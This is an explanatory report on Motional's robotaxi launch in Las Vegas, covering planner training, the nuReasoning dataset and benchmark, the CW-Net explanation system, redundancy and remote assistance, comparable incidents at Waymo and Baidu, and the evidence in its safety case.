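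In reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results, instead of copying a recorded answer. For example, it might practise merging onto a highway in front of a driver who speeds up to close the gap. Recordings contain few such moments and show only the results of the human driver's choice, so a model that learns from them alone never experiences the results of its own mistakes. In simulation, it can misjudge the gap thousands of times without hurting anyone, and engineers can invent versions of the merge that no car has recorded.

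Major says this simulated practice runs to billions of miles, including self-play, in which copies of a model typically control several road users at once. Hyundai and Motional reported about 2 million real autonomous miles in January, so even one billion would be 500 times as many. Simulated miles are worth less than real ones, though. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than drivers on the Strip, the model will learn to drive too aggressively. The rewards also need careful balancing, because if the penalty for a collision is large and the reward for progress is small, the model scores best by never moving the car.

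Major also mentions behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy expert drivers. This is a form of supervised learning, with the expert's path as the correct answer. Its known weakness is drift. If the car strays 30 centimetres from the expert's path, the recordings may not cover its new position, so its next decision is likely to be a little worse, and the error can grow. Practice in a simulator helps because it includes recovering from such errors.

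The comfort gains came from the prediction model. Major reports no results for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the planner in the cars now carrying Uber customers was trained with it.

### nuReasoning, a public dataset of rare situations

In 2026 Motional published some of its rare driving situations in nuReasoning, a dataset it made with the Mobility Lab of the University of California, Los Angeles. A small first part came out in June and the full set in September. Motional had already released nuScenes, a 2019 dataset for perception research, and nuPlan, a dataset for planning. Academics can use nuReasoning for free, but companies need a licence.

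The new element is a set of labels that explain decisions. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) argues that there are far too many edge cases to write a protocol for each, so models need something closer to common sense. One clip in the dataset shows why a recorded path may not be enough. A car stops at a construction zone at night. A model that only copied the path might learn to stop at construction zones, but the label explains that the car stopped because a small animal was crossing ahead and barriers blocked the way around it.

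Each of the 20,000 clips lasts 20 seconds, with ten seconds on either side of the moment when the driver had to decide something. According to Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, a clip contains views from several cameras, lidar data, a local map, the route, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions of surrounding objects, all at ten frames a second. The labels are of three kinds:

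- Spatial labels describe where things are, how they are moving and whether they may get in the car's way.
- Decision labels give the action taken, such as "slow down gently" with no sideways movement, and a one-sentence reason for it.
- Counterfactual labels rate other actions the driver could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

The 247,000 reasoning annotations Motional advertises are moments with a spatial label, about 13 per clip. Only 57,000 moments, three per clip, have the decision and counterfactual labels that make the dataset unusual.

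#### How Motional and UCLA chose and labelled the clips

Kannan says the process started with 10,000 hours of logs. After an initial filter, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro analyzed the front-camera video of more than 100,000 half-minute clips and scored each clip from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted about 82% of them.

A clip scored well only if the unusual thing changed what the car did. This sensibly excludes a crane that stands beside the road and affects nobody. But it also lowers the scores of clips in which the driver should have reacted to a hazard and didn't, which would be among the most instructive.

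Most of the clips are moderately difficult. About 81% scored 5 or 6, meaning they involved a clear reaction but no near-conflict, and 0.4% (around 80 clips) scored 9 or 10. Roadworks account for 43% of the training clips.

Gemini also wrote the first draft of the decision and counterfactual labels, using the camera images, the car's speed, the map and the path the car went on to take. One expert then checked each draft and a second audited the result. The experts agreed with about 85% of the decision drafts and 76% of the counterfactual ones before making corrections, and they dropped cases that stayed ambiguous. The object positions are more reliable because they come from lidar and a separate tracking system.

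The main weakness of the decision labels is hindsight. Gemini was instructed to treat the path as correct and, if the images seemed to conflict with it, to interpret the scene so that the path made sense. If a driver braked because he mistook a shadow for a dog, Gemini might attribute the braking to a van parked nearby. The reviewers should catch the worst of these errors, but they can't ask the driver. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the labels explanations of observed behaviour, not the driver's actual reasoning. In its press release, Motional goes further and promises an understanding of why specific actions were taken.

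It is also unclear who was driving. Kannan says the data comes from human driving logs, but the release says the autonomous vehicle stopped for the animal. If Kannan is right, the dataset mostly records how Motional's human drivers handled rare situations and is not evidence of how well the software handles them.

#### What the benchmark measures and how the models scored

Motional and UCLA also opened a public challenge, with winners due to be announced at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December. The challenge uses 1,000 clips with private answers to test how well entrants' models answer questions about a scene and plan a path.

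The paper's planning score compares the model's path over the next five seconds with the recorded one:

score = 100 × C × D × (0.3 P + 0.2 S + 0.5 H)

C is 1 if the path causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a cone, and 0 if it hits a road user. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it doesn't. P is progress along the route compared with the human's, and S is 1 for a smooth ride and 0 otherwise. H depends on the distance between the path's endpoint and the human's, falling from 1 at one metre to 0 at eight metres.

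A smooth path that makes 90% of the human's progress and ends three metres from the human's endpoint, which gives an H of 0.80, scores 87. The same path scores about 44 if it clips a cone and zero if it hits a pedestrian.

Half of the bracket depends on how closely the model matches one particular human driver, so good driving can lose points. If that driver waited at a roadworks sign and the model safely drove through at 10 miles an hour, the model would end up 22 metres further on and could score at most 50.

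Huang and colleagues tested four existing models and their own, nuVLA, a vision-language-action model that plans from camera images:

| Model | What it learned from nuReasoning | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Nothing | 50.5 |
| UniAD | Recorded paths and overhead-view labels | 55.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Recorded paths | 57.9 |
| AutoVLA | Recorded paths and decision labels | 59.1 |
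| nuVLA | Recorded paths | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | Recorded paths and all three kinds of reasoning label | 73.1 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because they differ only in the reasoning labels. The labels added 8.3 points on average over three training runs, and the runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. The model does seem to learn something useful about planning from the labels, despite the hindsight problem.

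The model does not perform better when it writes out its reasons while driving. A version that did so scored slightly lower than a comparable version that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers 34 metres in 1.7 seconds.

Training on nuReasoning also raised the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open Chinese model, from 45% to 82% on counterfactual questions and from 54% to 70% on multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and traffic signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 38% on the counterfactual questions, although it had drafted the labels. It had much more information when drafting them, including the future path, but the gap suggests that the trained models partly learned this dataset's distinction between suboptimal and unsafe. Predicting movement remained very hard, and even the best trained model placed other road users within a metre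 of their true path, averaged over five seconds, only 0.2% of the time.

None of these models is close to good enough for a driverless car. The best version of nuVLA planned a path off the drivable surface in nearly 4% of the test clips and caused a collision in between 4% and 7.5%. The clips are deliberately hard and nuVLA has no backup systems, but a robotaxi will meet such situations too. The other road users in the test repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the results can include collisions that a pedestrian would have avoided by jumping back, and leave out cases where the car would have confused another driver into braking.

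nuReasoning is therefore research. It confirms that Motional works on vision-language-action models, but neither Kannan nor the release says that the service cars use one, or that Motional trains their software on these labels.

### CW-Net and the reasons behind a decision

A model might output the explanation "stopping for the cyclist" when something else in its calculations caused the stop. Motional and MIT researchers developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to try to prevent such false explanations. The paper, by Eoin Kenny and colleagues, appeared in *Nature*, as Motional says. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* confirms the journal and gives the publication date as 2 September 2026.

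CW-Net sits in the middle of a learned planner and converts the planner's encoding of the scene, which people can't read, into scores for named concepts, perhaps 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 0.1 for "close to cyclist". In the main version, these scores feed into the final stage, which rates the possible paths, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. A display in the car can show the same scores, so it can't show one concept while the car stops because of another.

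The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners in benchmark tests.

That is a good result, but the explanations are faithful to the planner with CW-Net inside it, which imitates the original. They apply to the original planner only where the two would do the same thing. A difference of less than 1% on average could still be concentrated in the rare situations where an explanation matters most. The list of concepts also limits the explanations. If it doesn't include animals, a stop for an animal has to appear under another concept.

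The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety operator and drove it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" because the planner was reacting to a vehicle that did not exist.

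In the other, more worrying case, the separate emergency braking system stopped the car every time it approached a cyclist, because the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The operator naturally assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and became more careful around the cyclist after the concept scores showed that it was not.

The planner failed at every one of these stops, leaving only one layer of protection. From the outside, the stops looked like competent driving, and a log that counted only collisions would have recorded them as successes. Any uneventful robotaxi ride could hide similar failures, so it would help if Motional published how often emergency braking activates per thousand miles.

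MIT News also reports a larger online study in which people without special training watched real situations from Las Vegas roads. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do. Neither MIT News nor Tomov gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Predicting a mistake on a screen is also easier than preventing one at the wheel, where the operator may have a second or two to read the display and brake.

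A driverless car has no operator to warn, so CW-Net would be useful mainly to engineers, who could search the logs for stops that happened for the wrong reason and use them in training.

There is no evidence that the cars on Uber's app use CW-Net, and Tomov suggests only that technology like it could one day become a requirement. Tomov says the tests used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's learned planner, which had "notable gaps". The current planner may not make the same mistake with a cyclist, but Tomov doesn't say whether Motional has repeated the test with it.

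## The car, its backup systems and remote help

Besides correcting bad driving, a safety operator deals with warning lights, blocked lanes, breakdowns and the police. In a driverless Motional car, duplicate hardware, automatic stops and control-centre staff have to take over this work.

Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 robotaxi on a dedicated assembly line in Singapore, and fits and calibrates the sensors in the factory, according to Motional. Precision matters because a lidar pointed half a degree to one side would place a pedestrian 100 metres ahead almost a metre from their true position.

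InsideEVs notes that the car keeps its steering wheel and pedals, unlike Zoox's pod or Tesla's planned Cybercab. They make the car easier to certify under federal vehicle standards and let staff drive it by hand. In driverless mode, the wheel and pedals do not respond, so a passenger who climbs into the front cannot take over.

### What the sensors measure and when they fail

The only full count of the sensors comes from Particle News, which lists 29:

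| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13 | Colour, shape and text, such as a red light or a road sign | Glare, darkness and dirt; poor at judging distance |
| Radar | 11 | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Coarse outlines; trouble separating stationary objects from their background |
| Lidar | 5 | Distance and three-dimensional shape, from reflected laser pulses | Dust, fog and heavy rain; no colour |

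Motional's *Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles* gives the total as "over 30" cameras, radars and lidars. The news summary may be slightly wrong or describe a different version of the car. According to Motional's *Building Our Robotaxi in Less Than a Year*, long-range lidar has a range of up to 300 metres in all directions, and short-range lidar covers the area right around the car. GPS and a motion sensor help determine the car's position.

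The car carries three kinds of sensor mainly so that they can check one another. On the Strip, for example, a camera may pick up a life-size person on a video screen. Lidar measures a flat surface there, so the software can conclude that nobody is standing in the road. Motional acknowledges that such images could be a problem for a car with only cameras.

These checks have limits. Only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light, so lidar and radar can't correct the software if it misreads a red light. Dust can also weaken cameras and lidar at the same time, and Motional's test cars have encountered sandstorms in Las Vegas. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so if dirt covers one sensor, others can still see part of the same area. If dust affects all the cameras and lidars, the car probably has to stop.

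### From a fault to a stop

Suppose one of the car's power supplies fails at 30 miles an hour on the Strip. Going by Motional's two safety documents, the response should be roughly this:

1. Monitors in the main computer, the vehicle platform and two interface controllers continually compare readings with set limits. (The interface controllers link the driving software to Hyundai's steering, brakes and motor.) The voltage drops below its limit, and the car generates a fault code.
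2. A second power supply takes over. The car also has backups for braking, steering, computing, internal communication and the measurement of the steering angle.
3. If the fault is serious enough, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. This can range from a controlled stop, if possible in a safe spot, to full braking.
4. The car stays stopped and preserves its data. It cannot drive itself again until Motional has reviewed the fault and cleared the car.

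A car travelling at 30 miles an hour stops in about 30 metres if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and in about 13 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The shorter stop isn't always safer, because the driver behind has to react to it. The backup systems are valuable mainly because a car that can still steer and brake may be able to leave the traffic lane before it stops. Motional does not say how often its cars manage this.

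The car also stops as soon as it safely can if a passenger opens a door while it is moving. If a passenger tampers with the controls, the car first ignores the input and displays a warning, and it can then stop.

Motional says that no single failure should create an unreasonable risk. Duplicate parts help meet that aim, but they protect much better against independent failures than against failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two braking circuits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1 in 100 million. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both circuits, such as a software bug, that chance rises to about 1 in a million.

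The car has two recorders. Hyundai's airbag module stores data about collisions but not about the self-driving system. Motional says a separate system records collisions, minimal risk manoeuvres and disengagements (moments when the self-driving system switches off). The company could therefore calculate how many minimal risk manoeuvres its cars perform per thousand miles, but it has not published the figure.

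### Automatic emergency braking

A separate automatic emergency braking system, which works with the car's radar, is meant for cases when the software is driving the car toward a collision even though nothing has broken.

Systems of this kind typically estimate the time to a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If the car is 15 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 10 metres a second, it has 1.5 seconds left. The car can stop from that speed in about 7 metres if it brakes hard, so the system can still prevent the crash. The system doesn't need to know the route or why the planner chose this path, which is why it could stop the car for the cyclist in the CW-Net tests.

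Emergency braking systems usually activate only when a crash is close, because braking earlier would cause many false alarms. As a result, they can sometimes only reduce the speed of the impact.

### How an agent helps with a blocked lane

Motional's remote agents work in a centre in Las Vegas. Samuel Wempe, who handles the company's government relations, describes their work in Motional's letter to Senator Edward Markey (Wempe, 2026). Markey was investigating how self-driving companies use remote staff.

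If, for example, a broken-down shuttle blocks the lane to a casino's drop-off point, the car stops and sends an agent a request with information about the scene and a proposed plan, such as waiting. The agent sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors, and can approve the plan or suggest a different path, such as two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane. The agent can't access cameras or microphones in the cabin, so passengers who need help contact customer support instead.

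The driving software then checks the surroundings again as the car is about to move. If a pedestrian has stepped into the new path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional can send staff to the car.

Wempe stresses that agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that control never passes to them. That is true of the steering and pedals, but agents have considerable influence over what the car does. They can start a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Motional's self-assessment, and near an emergency scene they can direct the car to move or stop. In the example, the car might have waited behind the shuttle indefinitely without the agent's judgement.

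Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry's account of remote help is a way to "dodge accountability for prematurely removing safety drivers". Whether that is fair to Motional depends largely on how often its cars need help.

Motional does not disclose this, and neither do the six other companies that Markey questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional also has not published how many cars each agent looks after.

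Wempe does give one trend. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 only about 6% did, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These percentages don't show whether requests became less frequent overall. If the cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022 and the 10 that did not concern obstacles stayed constant, the total over that distance would now be about 11. But the total could also still be 100, with 94 requests about other things.

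Information takes about 300 milliseconds to get from a Motional car to the agent and 80 to get back, according to figures obtained by Markey's office. The office cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The delay is less worrying for Motional because its agents don't drive and its cars are usually stationary or very slow when they request help. At 5 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 centimetres in the combined 380 milliseconds. An agent probably takes much longer than that to pick up the request, look at the scene and decide. Motional measures how long agents take to connect and to resolve a request, but Wempe gives no results.

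Agents train for about 60 days, in the classroom, on a closed course and on the job under supervision. Markey also asked the companies about working hours and fatigue. Remote staff at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, work 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Wempe's letter does not mention shift lengths or fatigue rules.

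### When the agent is wrong

The clearest documented case of bad advice involves Waymo and appears in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

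Every company that Markey questioned had assured him that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office rightly thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. Motional says its car checks its surroundings before moving and will not proceed if it detects a safety risk, such as an object in its path. This should work well if an agent overlooks a pedestrian in front of the car. It would work less well for a school bus, because the lane beside the bus may be empty when the car checks, and a child might then run into the lane. The car would also have contacted the agent because it could not tell with confidence whether the bus's signals were on, so it would have no firm basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

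A stricter design could require more than an agent's answer in some cases. For example, the car could stay stopped for any vehicle that might be a school bus until the stop arms folded in, or it could require a second agent to agree. Motional may do something like this, but neither Wempe nor the safety documents describe it.

Wempe reported in March 2026 that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near-miss at Motional. This is only partly reassuring, because at the time the passenger service still had operators aboard who could correct the effects of bad advice.

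### Lost connections and many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo cars blocked streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or fire.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

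For example, suppose 20 cars share two agents and each request takes a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour at random times, the agents are busy for a sixth of their time. If all 20 request help at the same moment, the last car waits nine minutes before an agent looks at its request.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also pointed out in a post that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

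Motional's service has fewer than two dozen cars, so its agents are much less likely to face a backlog on Waymo's scale. Whether they could handle a citywide failure depends on how many are on duty. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, includes staffing ratios among seven elements of a safe operations centre in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025).

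If the connection drops while an agent is helping a Motional car, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Wempe says the cars can operate safely with poor communications, but that Motional brings them to a safe state after a loss of connection "out of an abundance of caution". This is probably the right policy for a single car. If the network failed across the whole Strip, though, it would stop all the cars there at about the same time, so the service can't run for long without a connection.

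### When Motional takes cars off the road

Speaking to Fortune (2025), Koopman blamed the San Francisco disruption on an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

Motional has a written policy for suspending operations, which it calls grounding. It can ground one car, part of the fleet or all of it. The reasons it lists include natural disasters, civil unrest, poor connectivity, road incidents, orders from regulators and suspected faults. Operations resume only after staff have evaluated the problem, put fixes in place and received authorisation. Any employee who sees an immediate danger can file a "Red Button" report. Managers review these reports, which can lead to a grounding.

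The policy covers the conditions that caused trouble in San Francisco. Motional has not published its thresholds, such as how long a network fault must last or how many cars must be stuck before it suspends the service. Koopman criticized Waymo for delaying such a suspension.

Grounding the cars also doesn't clear them from the streets by itself. Motional says staff in its Command Center, which tracks every car in real time, can call a car back to the garage. But during a power cut, a returning car would have to cross the same dark junctions as a car with a passenger. Motional could instead tell its cars to pull over, but then it would need enough staff to collect them.

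### Stopping in a dangerous place

A minimal risk manoeuvre can still stop a car in a risky place. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure, and Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that the failure triggered the cars' safety stops.

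The Republic reported that some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and that passengers were afraid to get out. Passengers waited for up to two hours. One needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative, according to a journalist's post quoted in Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic*. Videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, but the police knew of no injuries.

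The Wuhan failure also shows why duplicate hardware isn't enough. Backup brakes and power supplies in each car do little if one fault in a shared system stops the whole fleet.

Motional's cars are supposed to take the road into account when they choose how to stop. That should help after a minor fault, but after a severe one the car may brake as hard as it can in its lane, because continuing to drive could be worse. A stop in the middle of the Strip would usually be less dangerous than one on an elevated ring road, since traffic is slower and help is closer.

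On the Strip, a staffed support car will follow directly behind each driverless car as an additional safeguard, according to Motional's plan for police and firefighters in Nevada (Motional, 2026). The staff can reach a stranded car within moments, and their car partly shields it from traffic behind. But every trip there still needs a human to drive the support car, which affects what the service costs.

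The plan was available by March, so Motional may have dropped the support cars before the December launch. If it still uses them, the service depends on nearby staff much more than one would guess from the empty driver's seat, and Motional has not yet shown that its cars can work on the Strip without an escort.

### What police and firefighters have to do

A crew that finds a Motional car in its way or at a crash can call a hotline at any hour. The plan also gives the steps for making the car safe:

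1. Approach from the side and block the wheels. An electric car makes no engine noise, so it may seem to be off when it isn't.
2. Open a door. If the car is locked and time is short, break the front left window.
3. Put the car in park, then press the red button between the front seats to switch off self-driving. Not every car has this button.
4. Turn the car off, and hand it over to Motional's staff when the work is done.

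Motional wants its own staff to move the car, but allows responders to do it in an emergency if no staff are available. Responders have to pull the red button back up and turn a key to manual mode, because the steering wheel and pedals don't control the car in driverless mode. The plan doesn't give the key's location, which could be the most important missing detail for a fire crew when a robotaxi is blocking the street.

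## The evidence that the car is safe without a human at the wheel

No federal performance standard exists for self-driving cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough to drive alone, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Motional based its decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use. TÜV SÜD, Hyundai and Uber carried out reviews before the launch.

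The published material gives good reason to think that Motional worked through the risks systematically. It contains very little evidence about how often the cars would crash without an operator. The service opened on 2 December with fewer than two dozen cars, so it cannot yet have produced enough data to estimate that rate.

### Motional's safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. Motional's top claim is that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Motional supports it with three pillars:

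- "Operate with Responsibility" covers the organisation, including training, maintenance, remote help and the way staff report and investigate problems.
- "Architect for Resilience" covers backup hardware and automatic stops, as well as cybersecurity and misuse by passengers.
- "Drive with Competency" covers the driving itself, which should be at least as good as a competent human's.

Take the man who steps out from behind a shuttle van. Under the third pillar, engineers might claim that the car gives way to people who emerge from behind parked vehicles. They could support this with 1,000 simulated versions of the scene, 40 runs past a moving dummy on a test track, and the rate of near misses outside casinos. A good reviewer would then look for gaps. If all 40 dummy runs took place in daylight, the claim has little physical evidence behind it for the night, when the Strip is busy. (The claim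 and the numbers are invented.)

The framework comes mainly from UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving products. Its principal author was Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor who criticises the industry's account of remote help. UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case should address but sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies can both follow it yet accept quite different levels of risk.

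Motional also draws on two car industry standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a failed power supply, and ISO 21448, which covers a car that does the wrong thing without any fault. The experimental planner that kept choosing a path into a cyclist in the CW-Net tests would come under ISO 21448, because nothing had broken. Errors of this second kind are probably the harder part of the case for a car that relies on learned models, because engineers can list the components that might fail but not every situation that a network might misjudge.

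It is unclear how much risk Motional regards as unreasonable. Motional compares its cars with expert human drivers, crash statistics for the whole population and technical risk models, and it tracks collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and traffic violations. But neither its safety page nor its self-assessment gives a limit for any of these. The choice of comparison matters a lot because the population includes drunk and exhausted drivers and is much easier to beat than an expert. Zoox (2026), which runs a rival robotaxi service in Las Vegas, states a more definite goal of being "significantly safer than a human driver" and adds up the remaining risks into a total.

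### How the Safety Review Board approves a release

New software goes through several rounds of testing before it can drive a car with nobody at the wheel. Motional tests changes daily, sometimes in shadow mode, in which a new feature processes real road data without controlling the car. Promising daily versions become release candidates, and the best candidate becomes the "best-known release" and goes through a longer validation campaign.

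The Safety Review Board, made up of Motional's department heads, has the final say. It approves the safety case, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and decides whether software releases, hardware changes and new deployments can go ahead.

Such a board has the knowledge to judge the evidence, but its members also have a stake in the company's schedule. Motional had promised a driverless service by the end of 2026 after missing the same goal in 2023, and a no-go vote in November could well have made it miss again. Motional tries to counter this pressure with anonymous reporting and a safety team that looks for flaws in the case. It mentions no outside members on the board. It would help to know how often the board has rejected a release. If it never has, either the engineers submit only excellent releases or the board's review isn't very demanding.

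### What each kind of test contributes

Motional uses two kinds of simulation. In synthetic simulation, engineers build a scene and can vary it. For example, they can make 60 versions of one scene by combining five moments at which a pedestrian steps out, four walking speeds and three kinds of weather. This is the only safe way to test dangerous situations in large numbers. However, it covers only what somebody thought to include, and the results are misleading if the simulated pedestrians or sensors behave unlike real ones.

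The other kind, which Motional calls resimulation, replays an event from a real drive with new software controlling the car. If an operator took over because the car was slow to brake for a cyclist, engineers can run the new version on that log and check whether it brakes earlier. Motional can turn any recorded mistake into a permanent test. The replay becomes less realistic, though, as the car's behavior diverges from the original drive. If the car now slows down sooner, the recorded cyclist may still swerve, even though the real one might have ridden straight on.

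Motional puts every major release through 15 years' worth of simulated driving, according to its self-assessment. It does not convert this into miles, and the total depends on what it counts as a year. An average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year, or about 200,000 in 15 years. A car driving day and night at 20 miles an hour would cover 2.6 million over the same period. The lower figure seems more likely, because Motional says on its safety page that it runs resimulation over "hundreds of thousands of driving miles" before any update reaches public roads.

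A simulated mile full of jaywalkers and sudden lane changes tests the car far more than a mile of empty road. The self-assessment doesn't give the mix of scenes or the pass marks, so the 15 years are hard to interpret.

There was also no international standard for showing that virtual tests are trustworthy until the International Organization for Standardization published one in November 2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. That was less than a month before the launch, so Motional's safety case can hardly have relied on the finished version.

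Motional checks its simulator on closed courses by staging a scene physically and comparing the result with the simulated one. If the simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a dummy but the real car stops only 0.3 metres short, engineers know to distrust similar simulated results until they find the cause. Motional also tests the complete car on these courses, including in standard trials such as those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. Every run takes time and equipment, so a track can't cover nearly as many variations as the simulator.

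Motional uses testing on public roads to judge whether the rate of hazards that nobody anticipated is low enough, but a small fleet can easily miss rare ones. If a hazard turns up once every 500,000 miles on average, a fleet that drives 500,000 miles has a 37% chance of never encountering it.

### What TÜV SÜD, Uber and Hyundai reviewed

Shortly before the launch, Motional announced that all three reviews were complete. They differ a good deal in independence and in how much Motional's safety page discloses about them:

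| Reviewer | Relationship to Motional | What it examined | Standard | Result on the safety page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | Outside assessor that Motional engaged | The safety case programme, the structure of the driverless safety case, and supporting evidence | An industry best practice from October 2025, and further assessment criteria | The programme conforms, and the structure is in line with industry practice |
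| Uber | Commercial partner | The safety case and programme | Uber's own guidelines | Uber completed the review, which it requires before cars join its network |
| Hyundai | Majority owner and builder of the car | No details | No details | No details |

TÜV SÜD's review is the most substantial. It applied SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), a 21-page guide to judging whether the arguments in a safety case are credible and well supported. The guide comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose members include Uber, Waymo and Zoox (Blanco, 2025), and Motional also takes part.

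TÜV SÜD measured Motional against guidance that the industry wrote for itself. That is normal for technical standards, and few outsiders know enough to write them, but it is a reason not to treat conformity as a very demanding test.

When Motional engaged TÜV SÜD for the Ioniq 5 in 2022, the assessor's engineers were to review Motional's processes, system designs and analytical data, according to EMobility+'s *Motional Enlists TÜV SÜD as Part of the Safety Evaluation* (2022). Motional confirms that TÜV SÜD reviewed supporting evidence for the driverless safety case. But the conclusion on the safety page is about the structure of the case. The page doesn't list any weaknesses found in the review or give TÜV SÜD's opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

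Uber (2025) says it asks partners for a safety plan, holds meetings about it and attends an on-site demonstration. It assesses "the credibility and integrity of a partner's submission" but does not verify the evidence behind it or the vehicle's functional safety. Partners must self-certify that their cars can operate safely. A car's presence on Uber's app therefore doesn't mean Uber has found it safe enough for public roads.

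None of the published results gives a crash rate. An assessor can find that a safety argument is orderly, that every claim has evidence and that the company is open about the gaps, and the cars may still crash more than expected because the simulator was wrong in a way nobody noticed. TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case programme and confirmed that it followed the same best practice, according to Waymo (2025), so the two companies look much the same in these audits. But Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025, and Motional's have driven very few, so there is far better evidence about how Waymo's cars perform.

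### What 2 million miles without an at-fault crash can show

Motional's main safety statistic is that its cars have driven more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. Suppose for the moment that "incident" means a crash, that all the miles were alike, and that at-fault crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is then

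P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

If r is high, a clean record would take a lot of luck. The usual upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so

upper bound on r ≈ 3 / n

With 2 million miles, the upper bound on the crash rate is 1.5 at-fault crashes per million miles, or one every 667,000 miles. The true rate could be much lower.

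At face value, this result would suggest that Motional's cars cause crashes no more often than ordinary drivers do. American police record about 6 million crashes a year over a little more than 3 trillion miles of driving, or just under two per million miles, and at least one driver is at fault in nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because police records omit many minor crashes and city streets have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole.

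An operator was in the car for nearly all of those miles, so the record does not show how safe the car is now that it drives alone. Suppose operators had to take over once every 10,000 miles, and one takeover in 20 prevented a crash that would have been the car's fault. Over 2 million miles, that would be 200 takeovers and ten prevented crashes. Motional could still truthfully report a perfect record, but without operators the cars would have caused five crashes per million miles, more than three times the upper bound.

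Motional could estimate how safely the car would have driven without the operator by replaying each takeover in simulation with the intervention removed. Neither its self-assessment nor its safety page gives the number of takeovers or the results of such replays.

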